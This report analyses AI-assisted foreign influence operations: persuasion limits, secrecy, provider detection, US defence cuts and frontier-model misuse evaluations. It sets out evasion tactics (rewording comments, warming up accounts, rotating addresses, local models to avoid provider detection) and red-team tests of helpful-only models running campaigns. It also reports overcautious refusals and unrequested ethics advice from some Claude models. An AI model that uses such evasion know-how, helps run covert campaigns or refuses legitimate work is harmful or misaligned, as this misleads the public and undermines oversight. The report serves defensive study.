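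Finding enough listeners is harder than paying for them. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a reward, 73 had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them. A covert operation might do worse, since a university placed these advertisements and people tend to trust universities. Those 57,000 people would also have been persuaded only to support a policy, and nobody knows how many would change their vote over it.

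### Tailoring messages to individuals

GoLaxy, the Chinese company whose papers were leaked, is the most cited example of AI propaganda tailored to each reader. Researchers at Vanderbilt University made the papers public in 2025. The papers describe a system that builds profiles from people's social media posts and delivers messages through lifelike personas. They also show that the company had collected profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. GoLaxy told the *New York Times* that it had not built a bot network or a psychological profiling tool, and had not worked on elections.

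Whoever is right, the papers describe a capability, not its effect, which experiments suggest would be small. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's initial opinion and reasons for holding it, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age, gender and party. Across all methods, this added 0.43 points to an effect of around ten points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

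Other studies do find a benefit from personalisation, and wrong guesses about the recipient may help explain why the results differ. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of them, while messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. If a wrong guess reduces a message's effect as much as a right one increases it, an operator whose profiles are right 60% of the time gets only a fifth of the benefit that perfect profiles would give. Profiles built from scraped posts probably contain many wrong guesses.

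These experiments test whether a profile helps a model word its message, not whether it helps an operator choose whom to approach, because the researchers had already chosen the participants. A file on 117 members of Congress may help little with phrasing but a lot with finding the one who is undecided, has debts or is angry with the party leadership. Intelligence services kept such files long before language models existed, but a model can read far more posts than a case officer can.

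### Whether demand limits misinformation

*Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, argues that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown, partly because people's attention is limited. The internet already holds more false stories than anyone could read, and most people see few of them. A small group of highly partisan users consumes most of the supply because they want stories that fit their views. Those users can already find plenty, and producing more would not give them more time to read.

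They make a similar argument about quality and personalisation. A false story doesn't need to be well made to satisfy people who want it to be true, and other people mostly rely on news sources that a better fake can't easily displace. Personalising messages is difficult and has small effects.

Eady's findings fit much of this. The agency's posts made up less than 3% of the political posts in the average respondent's timeline in the last month, and most of them appeared in the timelines of a very small group. Lack of demand doesn't fully explain this pattern. Most people came across the posts through retweets without looking for them, so their exposure depended on what their friends shared.

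Even in a very close election, an operator with enough money could run out of people willing to talk before it persuaded enough of them to change the result. Suppose 20,000 votes separate the candidates in a region with 4 million adults, so that 10,000 people would have to switch sides. At $74 each, this would cost $740,000, far less than the nearly $10 million that prosecutors say RT employees sent to Tenet Media. But if the operator offered every adult a paid chat and got Chen's response rate, it would hold about 35,000 conversations and persuade fewer than 1,800 people. It would also need to know in advance which region would be close.

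An operation also may not need to persuade anyone of its message. Storm-1516 got people talking about corruption whether or not they believed its stories. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Internet Research Agency's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that its campaign had worked, which damaged trust in the election. Journalists and politicians themselves created much of the demand for claims that it had worked.

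Small elite audiences are the hardest case for the demand argument, because averages across the public are a poor guide to them. If Tolmark's parliament is due to approve the lease by three votes, Varnia has to change only two members' minds. With the 5-point lasting effect from Chen's surveys, it would expect to need 40 conversations with persuadable members, and there may be only six. Unlike people on a survey site, members of parliament know the subject, answer to a party whip, and have staff who read most of their messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about an issue, and they note that this lead may not hold against persuaders the audience knows and trusts. Varnia would probably do better to work through a colleague the undecided members have trusted for years, though a model could write that colleague's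 talking points.

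## Secrecy and feedback: staying hidden and knowing what works

Secrecy and feedback limited influence operations long before social media, although lists of AI risks often leave them out. If Varnia works through a colleague whom the undecided members trust, that colleague can later tell a prosecutor who supplied the talking points. If a member then votes against the lease, Varnia won't know whether the conversation or a constituent's letter changed that member's mind.

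### What defectors gave away

The StB, Czechoslovakia's security service, sank chests in Black Lake, near the West German border, where divers working with a Czechoslovak television crew found them in the summer of 1964. The government soon showed the press Nazi papers that Moscow had supplied, claiming they came from the chests. The aim was to embarrass West German politicians and keep up pressure on Bonn to extend the time limit for prosecuting Nazi crimes.

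The papers were largely genuine, so an expert could have studied them for years without finding the deception. Ladislav Bittman, one of the divers and then deputy head of the StB's disinformation department, revealed it. He defected after the Soviet-led invasion of 1968 and described the operation in a book.

Stanislav Levchenko's defection from Tokyo in October 1979 did more immediate damage, because many of the agents he knew about were still active. After he named his Japanese contacts, an editor resigned from the newspaper that had published a forged will attributed to Zhou Enlai.

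The danger grows quickly with the number of people involved. If each of *n* people has a chance *q* of exposing the operation in any one year, the chance that it stays secret for *t* years is

(1 − *q*)^(*nt*).

If each person involved has a 1% chance per year of exposing the operation, a 30-person operation has a 22% chance of staying secret for five years, compared with 78% for a five-person operation.

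Many operations don't need to stay secret for five years, though. West Germany extended the time limit in 1965, three years before Bittman defected. If Varnia only wants to win one vote in parliament, a defector who reveals the operation the following spring is too late to stop it.

### The Active Measures Working Group

The United States began to expose Soviet operations systematically in 1981, when it set up the Active Measures Working Group. The State Department chaired it, and members came from the CIA, the FBI, the Pentagon, the US Information Agency and other bodies. Most did this work part-time. They collected forgeries and planted stories from embassies around the world, worked out where each had come from, and published what they could prove without revealing secrets. They also briefed foreign officials and journalists in person.

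One member, Herbert Romerstein of the US Information Agency, caught a forger by marking a copy of a letter he had written before giving it to a Czechoslovak diplomat. In 1986 a forged letter in Romerstein's name reached the American press, describing a supposed plan to spread exaggerated stories about the Chernobyl disaster. The forger had evidently worked from the marked copy.

The group's best-known success was against the AIDS rumour. Its 1987 report on Soviet influence activities covered the rumour at length, and that October Mikhail Gorbachev complained about the report to George Shultz, the US secretary of state. Within days, prominent Soviet scientists publicly disowned the rumour, and it largely disappeared from the Soviet press.

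The group deserves only part of the credit. American health officials had refused to work with Soviet scientists on AIDS while the campaign continued, and Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington. Although people in other countries could keep repeating the story, the part-time committee had turned a rumour that took little effort to create into a diplomatic problem for Gorbachev.

### Takedowns since 2017

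Social media companies became the main investigators after the 2016 US election. In September 2017, Facebook reviewed its advertising sales and found about 470 accounts and pages, probably run from Russia, that had spent roughly $100,000 on some 3,000 advertisements. By the end of 2022, its parent company, Meta, had removed more than 200 covert networks.

A takedown does the most damage to an operation that has built an audience. The Internet Research Agency lost pages with large followings that it had spent years building. Peace Data, its successor three years later, had hardly any readers when Facebook removed it after a tip from the FBI. Spamouflage also had much less to lose than the Internet Research Agency, and it carried on after Meta removed another 7,704 of its Facebook accounts in August 2023, following four years of earlier removals.

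Operators can make themselves hard to find, but they reach fewer readers as a result. Secondary Infektion used each account only once, so the accounts could not gain followers, but in 2020 investigators still could not say which Russian organisation was behind the operation.

Outsiders can also see less than they could a few years ago. Twitter stopped publishing its archives of state-linked posts after Elon Musk bought the company, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track how posts spread.

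### Why services rarely knew what worked

The Black Lake operation also shows how hard it is to learn from an apparent success. The StB wanted West Germany to extend the time limit, and it did. But a major trial of Auschwitz staff was under way in Frankfurt, and the government faced strong pressure at home and abroad for an extension.

The Stasi got about the best feedback an operation can get when it interfered in West Germany's no-confidence vote of 1972. The opposition fell two votes short, and the Stasi had paid at least one opposition member, Julius Steiner, 50,000 marks. Even then, the source of the money was disputed, because Steiner said it had come from a politician in the governing party.

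Rid describes Cold War services that could collect press cuttings but rarely show what readers thought of them. Officers also had reason to treat the cuttings as evidence of success, because their budgets and promotions depended on it. In 2026, the "Dark Clark" operators likewise took credit for events they had not caused.

In 2024, journalists obtained leaked files from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind much of Doppelgänger. The files show the same problem with much larger numbers. The agency counted 33.9 million comments posted by its accounts in the first four months of that year, or about 280,000 a day, but this count doesn't show how many people read them.

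Some of the agency's targets were no better as measures of success. One was to raise support for the AfD, a far-right German party, to 20%. The party won 20.8% of the vote in February 2025, but polls had already put it above 20% in 2023, and German voters had plenty of domestic reasons to support it.

The agency also collected Western news reports and official warnings about its campaigns and presented them as signs of success. Exposure can therefore be profitable for a contractor paid in this way. Rid, who studied the files, concluded that anxious Western coverage had given Doppelgänger its biggest boost.

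The feedback was even more circular in the Malaysian case in Anthropic's September 2026 report. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a platform it called "military-grade". The platform used census data and millions of voter records to plan messages about race, religion and royalty for each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its makers used Claude to build dashboards that tracked the likes and views each target received from the platform's own fake accounts.

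Users could set the number of artificial views in advance, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. A dashboard recorded figures in the millions for another senior official. Anthropic could not verify these figures, and even if accurate, they would show only that the system had delivered the views ordered. The company also pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator. Anthropic found no sign that it won one, but high figures would have helped the company sell its service.

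Defenders can't measure an influence campaign's effect much better than its operators can. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026), it is "notoriously difficult" to tell whether any such campaign has swayed an election, so U.S. government investigations have focused on how common the campaigns are and how they work.

### How AI helps operators stay hidden

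AI can reduce the number of people who know about an operation. The person in Bangladesh who produced hundreds of false stories alone had no colleagues who might defect. The clearest case of a smaller staff is a surveillance operation, a Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious affairs. Anthropic reports that the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now one office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. But the Chinese "cyber special operations" described by OpenAI still employed hundreds of people, so AI does not always make an operation smaller.

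AI can also reduce how much each person knows. In some of Anthropic's cases, operators stored their instructions, banned words and approved sources in files that an AI agent read at the start of each session, so the people producing content did not need to coordinate or know who the others were. A defector from such an operation could name fewer people than Levchenko did, although anyone who obtained the files would learn a lot.

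Repeated text is another clue that AI can remove, by wording each comment differently. Spamouflage's operators pasted the same comments across many sites, and some comments began with numbers that apparently came from a list.

Copied behaviour is harder to remove than copied text. Rewording LKM Company's articles would not have hidden that it registered the domains of its invented news sites within a ten-week period, or that most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025.

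OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar case. One group of accounts on X attacked American tariffs using text from ChatGPT. Another falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, and none of its posts seemed to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI still judged that the two groups were probably linked, because accounts from both had quoted the same post by a stranger within a few hours, and all the accounts that quoted it were new and had few or no followers.

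Software can also disguise some of this behaviour. The Malaysian platform "warmed up" its accounts so that they looked established before it used them, and regularly changed their internet addresses. But if a new account has to behave normally for weeks first, it can't be used in an argument that started today.

### What the model's provider can see

Using a hosted model gives an operation a new way to be exposed, because the model runs on its provider's computers and the provider can see the work before the public does. The three Iranian institutions in Anthropic's report hid behind foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, but their staff repeatedly named their institutions, roles and locations in conversations with Claude. The operator whom Anthropic linked to the United Arab Emirates gave Claude a file naming the senior officials who would receive the work. People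 have to explain a task to get useful help with it, and the explanation often identifies them.

The Chinese operators described by OpenAI, probably a team at a private company working for provincial governments, went further and asked ChatGPT to edit work reports explaining how they planned to avoid detection on Facebook. The reports covered backup accounts, personas built around daily life, and ways of keeping accounts from appearing connected. Without the reports, an investigator at Facebook would have had to infer these methods from the accounts' behaviour.

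In the earlier example, cutting the staff from 30 to five raised the chance of staying secret for five years from 22% to 78%. If the smaller operation uses a hosted model whose provider has a 20% chance each year of catching and exposing it, the chance falls to 25%, which erases nearly all of the gain.

Nobody outside the companies knows the detection rate, and it can't be worked out from published cases, which leave out the operations that nobody caught. Seven of Anthropic's nine cases began with the company's own investigations or detection systems. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Wagner Group, led Anthropic to the radio operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to the Kenyan case. A ban is less serious than public exposure, since a banned operator who is never publicly named can start again elsewhere.

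Operators can remove this risk by running a model on their own machines. OpenAI says that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises locally run Chinese models, and the autonomous campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues reported also ran on downloadable models. Investigators then have to rely on what appears online, on informers and on intelligence agencies.

Operators don't always take this precaution. The Chinese teams that attacked American AI policy used an American model, and OpenAI could not tell why. One careless person can also expose work done on private machines, as the user linked to Chinese law enforcement did by asking ChatGPT to polish status reports. A smaller staff may therefore help protect an operation, because fewer people can make this mistake.

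### Could agents supply honest feedback?

An AI agent could post several versions of a message, count the responses and write more of whatever did best. It might also report failures that an officer would hide to protect their career. Chinese operators identified by OpenAI planned something similar on Facebook, combining ordinary posts with advertisements and repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences. But most of the posts that OpenAI found drew little or no engagement, so the operators had little to learn from.

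A rough rule shows how large an audience such tests need. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d* between two versions, when a share *p* of people normally respond, each version must reach about

16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

people. Suppose 1% of readers usually click on a link and a better headline raises this to 1.2%. Each headline needs about 40,000 readers before the agent can reliably tell them apart. A state broadcaster can supply them easily, but a new network of fake accounts usually can't, because its posts have hardly any real readers.

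Changes in opinion are much harder to measure than clicks. If the public is evenly split and a campaign moves 0.2% of people from one side to the other, detecting the shift would take surveys of about a million people who had seen the campaign and a million who had not. Detecting a two-point shift would still take 10,000 people in each group. An AI agent can write and analyse the survey, but it can't make that many people answer.

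Hackenburg and colleagues showed that good feedback would be useful by using measured changes of opinion to choose a model's replies. But there is no public evidence that any influence operation has collected comparable data from its targets.

Without such data, an agent will probably optimise what is easy to count. An agent guided by the Malaysian dashboards, for example, could have improved the campaign's figures by ordering more artificial views. Operators can also tell a model to leave out unwelcome information. When Claude marked claims as unverified for one producer of Russian state media, the producer told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. The producer was hiding doubts from readers, but a contractor could hide poor results from a client in the same way.

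Measuring results reliably can also make an operation easier to find. Facebook gives advertisers figures on how people respond, which are better than a contractor's own count. But advertisers have to pay, and Facebook found the Russian accounts in 2017 through its advertising sales.

AI may help the sponsor more than the contractor. A ministry that suspects its contractor of exaggerating could have its own AI agent check how many of the accounts replying to a campaign belong to real people. Analysts would need weeks to do this by hand, and it doesn't require knowing what the audience thinks. The check would show if a campaign had failed to find readers, but not whether a campaign with readers had changed anything.

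### How the United States reduced its own defences

How easily foreign operators can stay hidden depends partly on how hard governments look for them. In 2025, the United States closed or shrank several of the bodies that did this.

On 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which the first Trump administration had created (Fortune, 2025). Her stated reasons were to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and to end "risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion" (CyberScoop, 2025). The same order reduced penalties under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires many people working for foreign interests to register. The order came despite years of warnings from US intelligence agencies (NBC Connecticut, 2025).

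In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation. Its predecessor, the Global Engagement Center, had shut in December 2024 because Congress did not renew its mandate, The Japan Times reported. Rubio accused the office of spending public money "to actively silence and censor the voices of Americans", according to The Hill's *Rubio ends controversial State Department hub tracking foreign disinformation* (2025). Issue One, an American political reform group, objected that stopping foreign disinformation should have bipartisan support.

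The Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), followed in August. In its *Fact Sheet*, ODNI said the center was redundant because other intelligence offices already monitored foreign influence, and that cutting it would save at least $7 million a year. ODNI also alleged that officials had used the center and its predecessors to justify censorship. As its main example, it said the center's predecessor coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google in October 2020 on their responses to a newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop.

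Just Security's *What Just Happened?* answers that the center never recommended censoring a source or told people what to believe. It also credits the center with helping to debunk a Russian video, released before the 2024 election, that claimed to show postal ballots being destroyed in Pennsylvania. ODNI's example concerns 2020 and the defence mostly concerns 2024, so the two arguments only partly address each other. By law, the center can't formally close until 2028, but Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said it was ending "in all but name", according to Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million*.

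The Working Group's history partly supports both sides. Its members came from existing agencies and it had no large office of its own, so a separate center may not be necessary. But its members had clear instructions to find foreign operations and publish the evidence, and an agency can easily drop that task when merging it into other work.

Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, reported that the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, possibly with 900 layoffs. Just before the November 2026 midterms, CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts. It reported that intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but that their channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in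 Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026).

In September 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military cyber and intelligence agencies to make election defence a priority, according to *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That could replace some of the lost monitoring, but someone would still need to pass warnings on to county election officials.

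Nobody has measured how much easier these changes made it to stay hidden. Private investigators remain active, and Graphika and other researchers linked the Talarico video to Storm-1516. AI companies can also catch some operations that no government would have noticed. But the companies can't see work done on an operator's own machines, whereas an intelligence agency might intercept the operator's messages or recruit someone in the office. If more operators move to local models, the government's share of the investigative work will become harder to replace.

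## What current tests of frontier models measure

An AI company can catch an influence operation among its users only after releasing a model. Before release, it can run misuse evaluations, which test whether and how much a model would help someone cause a specified harm. Companies can't test for every harm, and they disagree about whether to test for manipulation.

### Who has promised to look for manipulation

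OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide which dangerous abilities it must measure before a release. Persuasion was one of the framework's four tracked categories from 2023 until OpenAI removed it in April 2025. OpenAI said it would address the risk through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The revised framework limited tracking to severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that were measurable and either sudden or irreversible. An operation that slowly turns a country against its allies does not fit these criteria well.

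This choice is defensible. If most operations fail because they can't find readers, a persuasion score is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and investigators who track real operations may learn more. But those investigators can't see operators who run a model on their own machines.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets the levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result.

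The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI signed the code, so it took on a duty in Europe to assess manipulation a few months after dropping persuasion from its own framework.

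Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports test results and accompanied the model's release in September, describes two tiers of risk. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. For Tier 2, it must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust, and change a person's beliefs over a long period without the person noticing. The tiers are part of the framework Anthropic uses to comply with the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

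Tier 1 sets a threshold for the labour a model can do, and Tier 2 adds credibility and persuasion. Neither tier specifies how many real people the model must reach, so a model could cross Tier 1 by building an excellent network even if nobody reads what it publishes.

### Will the model refuse?

In the simplest misuse evaluation, testers ask a model for something harmful and record whether it helps. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes such a test with 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half are harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign material, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them.

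Anthropic also simulated longer conversations in which a user works step by step towards an influence operation that uses fake personas or fabricated content. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time, and Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time.

In July, Anthropic added a conversational test for elections. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes 12 scenarios, including targeting voters by their psychology, writing code to help clone an elected official's voice, and packaging invented election claims to go viral. A simulated user asks for a little more at each turn. Anthropic ran each scenario ten times with different personas and lengths, and Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of the 120 conversations. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 90% on the same test, and it gave a harmless response to all but one of the 300 harmful single prompts.

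The single prompts no longer separate one model from another. The conversations are more informative, since about one in ten still goes wrong. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting improper help, a user who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

The true figure could be much lower, because the failures may cluster in a few scenarios and because Anthropic may close the account before the tenth attempt. Inappropriate responses are also not always useful to an operator. When a user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with invented identities, it kept declining but described how someone could construct one. That description would save an operator some thought, but they would still have to do most of the work of making the list.

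A greater weakness is that real operators often make requests that look harmless. LKM Company's orders for articles could have come from any legitimate advertising agency. Some of the operations in Anthropic's threat report may have used older models than those in these tests, but a request for a search-friendly article would be hard for any model to recognise as part of an influence operation.

Training a model to be more suspicious also makes it refuse some legitimate requests. Opus 5 declined to write tweets reacting to a debate in the voices of several fictional people, because someone could use the tweets as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. The refusal would hinder Varnia's service, but also a teacher preparing a lesson on political rhetoric.

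### Refusing real state propaganda

Companies' tests mostly compare their own models. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models from eight providers using claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns. Its monitoring system collects about a million articles and posts a week from state media, officials and covert outlets linked to the three governments. One language model rates how much harm each new claim would do if it were false and widely believed, and another checks the claim against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. Each week the test uses a new sample of 50 high-harm claims that the second model has not found to be true. Because the sample changes, developers can't train a model on the answers in advance.

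The test presents each claim to each model in four ways. The simplest is a request for a social media post, and the most elaborate casts the model as a news influencer or a campaigner. None of the prompts mentions disinformation or the claim's source. Another model then judges whether the response keeps the claim, makes it worse or removes most of its harm. The first two count as compliance. The judge agreed with human reviewers on compliance 92.3% of the time.

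| Model | Complied with state claims | Complied with harmless political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% |

The second column comes from a control test with 50 uncontroversial facts, such as Paris hosting the 2024 Olympics. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score on propaganda partly because it responded cautiously to political posts in general, often adding unrequested advice about journalistic ethics even to harmless ones. Mistral's Ministral models responded to the two kinds of claim in nearly the same way. They also made the claims worse in more than 60% of their responses. In one response, Ministral 8B added a line about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons".

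Counting refusals alone would be misleading, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results show. The model wrote a post every time, but it never made a claim worse, and in 35% of its responses it removed most or all of the harm. Much of the text would therefore have been useless for an operator's campaign.

A low score can also reflect censorship. When Quelle and colleagues asked for posts about 50 well-documented facts that are awkward for China's government, such as the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, DeepSeek V4 Flash's compliance fell to 18%. Kimi K3's fell to 24%, partly because its provider blocked 55 of the 200 requests before the model could answer. Some of Kimi's apparent resistance to propaganda may therefore come from avoiding sensitive subjects.

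Models complied most often when asked directly for a post, so an operator may not need a cover story. But the test covers only English. This is a serious gap because many operations work in other languages, in which the researchers expect models to comply more often.

The benchmark measures whether a model will do work that people could already do cheaply. If Claude refuses an operator's request, the operator can use Ministral 3B, a small downloadable model that complied 88% of the time. The operators who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead with it after ChatGPT refused. A high score fairly reflects one company's conduct, but one model's refusals do little to limit what Varnia can get written unless nearly every other capable model also scores well.

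### What a model can do when it doesn't refuse

Researchers remove a model's refusals to test its capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic reported its first test of whether a model could run an influence operation by itself. The model received tools for operating accounts on simulated social media platforms, which had moderators and opponents who pushed back. In one scenario, it had to run a fake grassroots campaign to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it had to find divisions between groups in a country and inflame them with emotional messages suited to each culture. Each scenario had 70 success criteria.

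Anthropic ran the test on two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The "helpful-only" version had less of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It met 59.5% of the criteria in the voter scenario and 42.1% in the other scenario. The version Anthropic gave its partners scored near 0% because it generally refused to start.

If Varnia's service openly asks the released model to run a campaign against the air base, the near-zero score predicts that it will get almost no help. That score doesn't measure how much help Varnia would get if it found a way around the refusals, stole the model, or waited for a rival to publish an equally capable one for anyone to download. The helpful-only score is a better guide to those cases. A company deciding whether to release a model needs both scores, because a very capable model with unreliable refusals is more dangerous than either score alone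 indicates.

Neither version covers the most common kind of misuse in the threat reports, in which a person runs the campaign and gives the released model one innocent-looking task at a time. Nobody needs to disguise tasks for the helpful-only model, and the released model received the whole plan at once.

Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most steps. It was weak at managing personas and networks and at coordinating the delivery of content, and outside evaluators reached similar conclusions. In its election post, Anthropic said that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had completed more than half the tasks. Mythos Preview's completion rate exceeds half only when averaged across the two scenarios.

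By July, Anthropic had made the test harder. The model now had to find phone numbers and email addresses before it could open accounts. It could read replies to its posts, and the client might change the campaign's aim halfway through. Account bans and rate limits interrupted its work. Anthropic also replaced the percentage with a score out of 32 and ran each scenario eight times at each of three sizes of campaign. These are the median scores of helpful-only models on the largest campaigns:

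| Model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run an operation by itself. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 within the range associated with Tier 2. The two models' scores differ by six points in the voter scenario and only two and a half in the other scenario. These gaps are small for models that were judged so differently, which suggests that the top of the scale is too compressed to measure much.

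Anthropic considers the test saturated, meaning the model performs at or near the highest level the simulation can measure. It also notes that Claude plays the people the campaign targets, while Tier 2 depends on whether real people come to trust the model and keep their changed beliefs. Anthropic therefore called the Tier 2 result "inconclusive". The released model still refused both scenarios.

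This reading is defensible, but the result is strong evidence about labour. Within five months, Anthropic went from describing a model that needed help with most steps to describing one that demonstrated "operational capability in running influence campaigns". The April and September scores cannot be compared directly because the test was redesigned, although the later version was meant to be harder. The result also fits the reports of agents running real but crude networks of fake accounts.

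The score is much weaker evidence about placement. Opening accounts and surviving bans are part of placement, and a model that can do both gives an operator more chances to find readers. But Anthropic describes only simulated social media, with no newspaper editors to persuade or radio stations to supply. The score measures how well the model executes a campaign, not whether the campaign would reach readers.

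The September figures are for an older model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's review of the new system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a separate section on malicious influence campaigns.

### A campaign against 10,000 simulated people

Anthropic's test scores only the operator. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also tries to measure opinion among the audience. It simulates a social network of 10,000 people, each played by a language model with its own persona and place in the network. In one run, these people talk among themselves. A matched run adds 1,000 covert operators, also played by the model, and a manager who gives them private instructions. The campaign's effect is how much further opinion moves towards its goal in the second run than in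 the first.

The campaign passes through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. An operator's post has no effect until a simulated person comes across it. A language model then judges the post, and a formula moves the reader's opinion on a scale from 0 to 10. The movement is

*p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*.

Here *p* is how persuasive the judge finds the post, *τ* is how much the reader trusts its source, and *u* is how easily this reader's opinion changes. The factor *r* shrinks when the reader sees the same post again, *λ* is a general rate of change for the topic, *d* is the direction of the message, and *γ* is the judge's confidence.

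A post with *p* = 0.5, *τ* = 0.4, *λ* = 0.1, *γ* = 0.8 and *u* = *r* = 1 moves the reader by 0.016 points, so 21 different posts of this kind would move the reader by about a third of a point. If the researchers set *λ* to 0.2, each post would move the reader twice as far.

Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 matched pairs of simulations for each of two campaigns. In the simulations, the first campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, and the second lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three results were statistically significant (p < 0.001), which shows only that the simulation produces consistent results. The researchers chose the formula that turns a post into a change of opinion, so more runs cannot show whether that formula is accurate for real people. They acknowledge that the results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

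The simulated campaign also had advantages over a real one. It had one operator for every ten members of the public. To match that ratio against Tolmark's four million adults, Varnia would need 400,000 active personas. About half of the simulated people interacted with an operator's account, whereas exposure to the Internet Research Agency's real tweets was concentrated in a small group. The manager could also see how opinions were moving, feedback that real services have lacked for a century. The paper leaves platform moderation for future work.

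Simulated people are more useful for studying how the parts of a campaign interact. A researcher can change how a feed selects posts, keep everything else the same and see whether the campaign still spreads. No platform would let an outsider test a hostile campaign on its users this way. The simulation also records every step between a post and a change of opinion, so the researcher can tell a campaign that nobody saw from one that people saw and ignored.

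The simulation can also suggest ideas to test on real people. In the first campaign, opinion moved by almost the same amount on Russia and on insects, but the simulated public wrote about three times as many posts about Russia. If real audiences behaved like this, the amount of talk about a story would be a poor guide to how many people it had persuaded. But the main results come from a single model, Gemma 4 31B, which wrote the posts, played the readers and judged the effect, so they may overstate how much the posts would persuade real people.

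### Which constraints the tests cover

Current tests cover placement and credibility less well than they cover a model's willingness to write. The refusal tests touch on both, for example by checking whether a model will help to clone a politician's voice. Two of the tests also simulate how posts spread through a network. No test includes an editor, a broadcaster or an influencer who could turn the operator down, although the operations with the widest reach mostly depended on such people.

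Current tests don't cover language skill any better. InfoOps Bench records whether a model writes a post, but not whether native speakers would believe a compatriot wrote it. Persuasion is the only constraint that researchers have often tested on real people, though in separate experiments with recruited participants. Quelle and colleagues cite a recent example, Akbulut et al. (2026), in which models told to manipulate people changed participants' beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health.

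None of the four kinds of test measures uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with a model than with the best tools available without it. Measuring uplift would require a second team to run the same campaign without the model. IO Factory has a comparison group, but it compares a campaign with no campaign.

| Constraint | Anthropic's refusal tests | InfoOps Bench | Anthropic's campaign test | IO Factory |
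|---|---|---|---|---|
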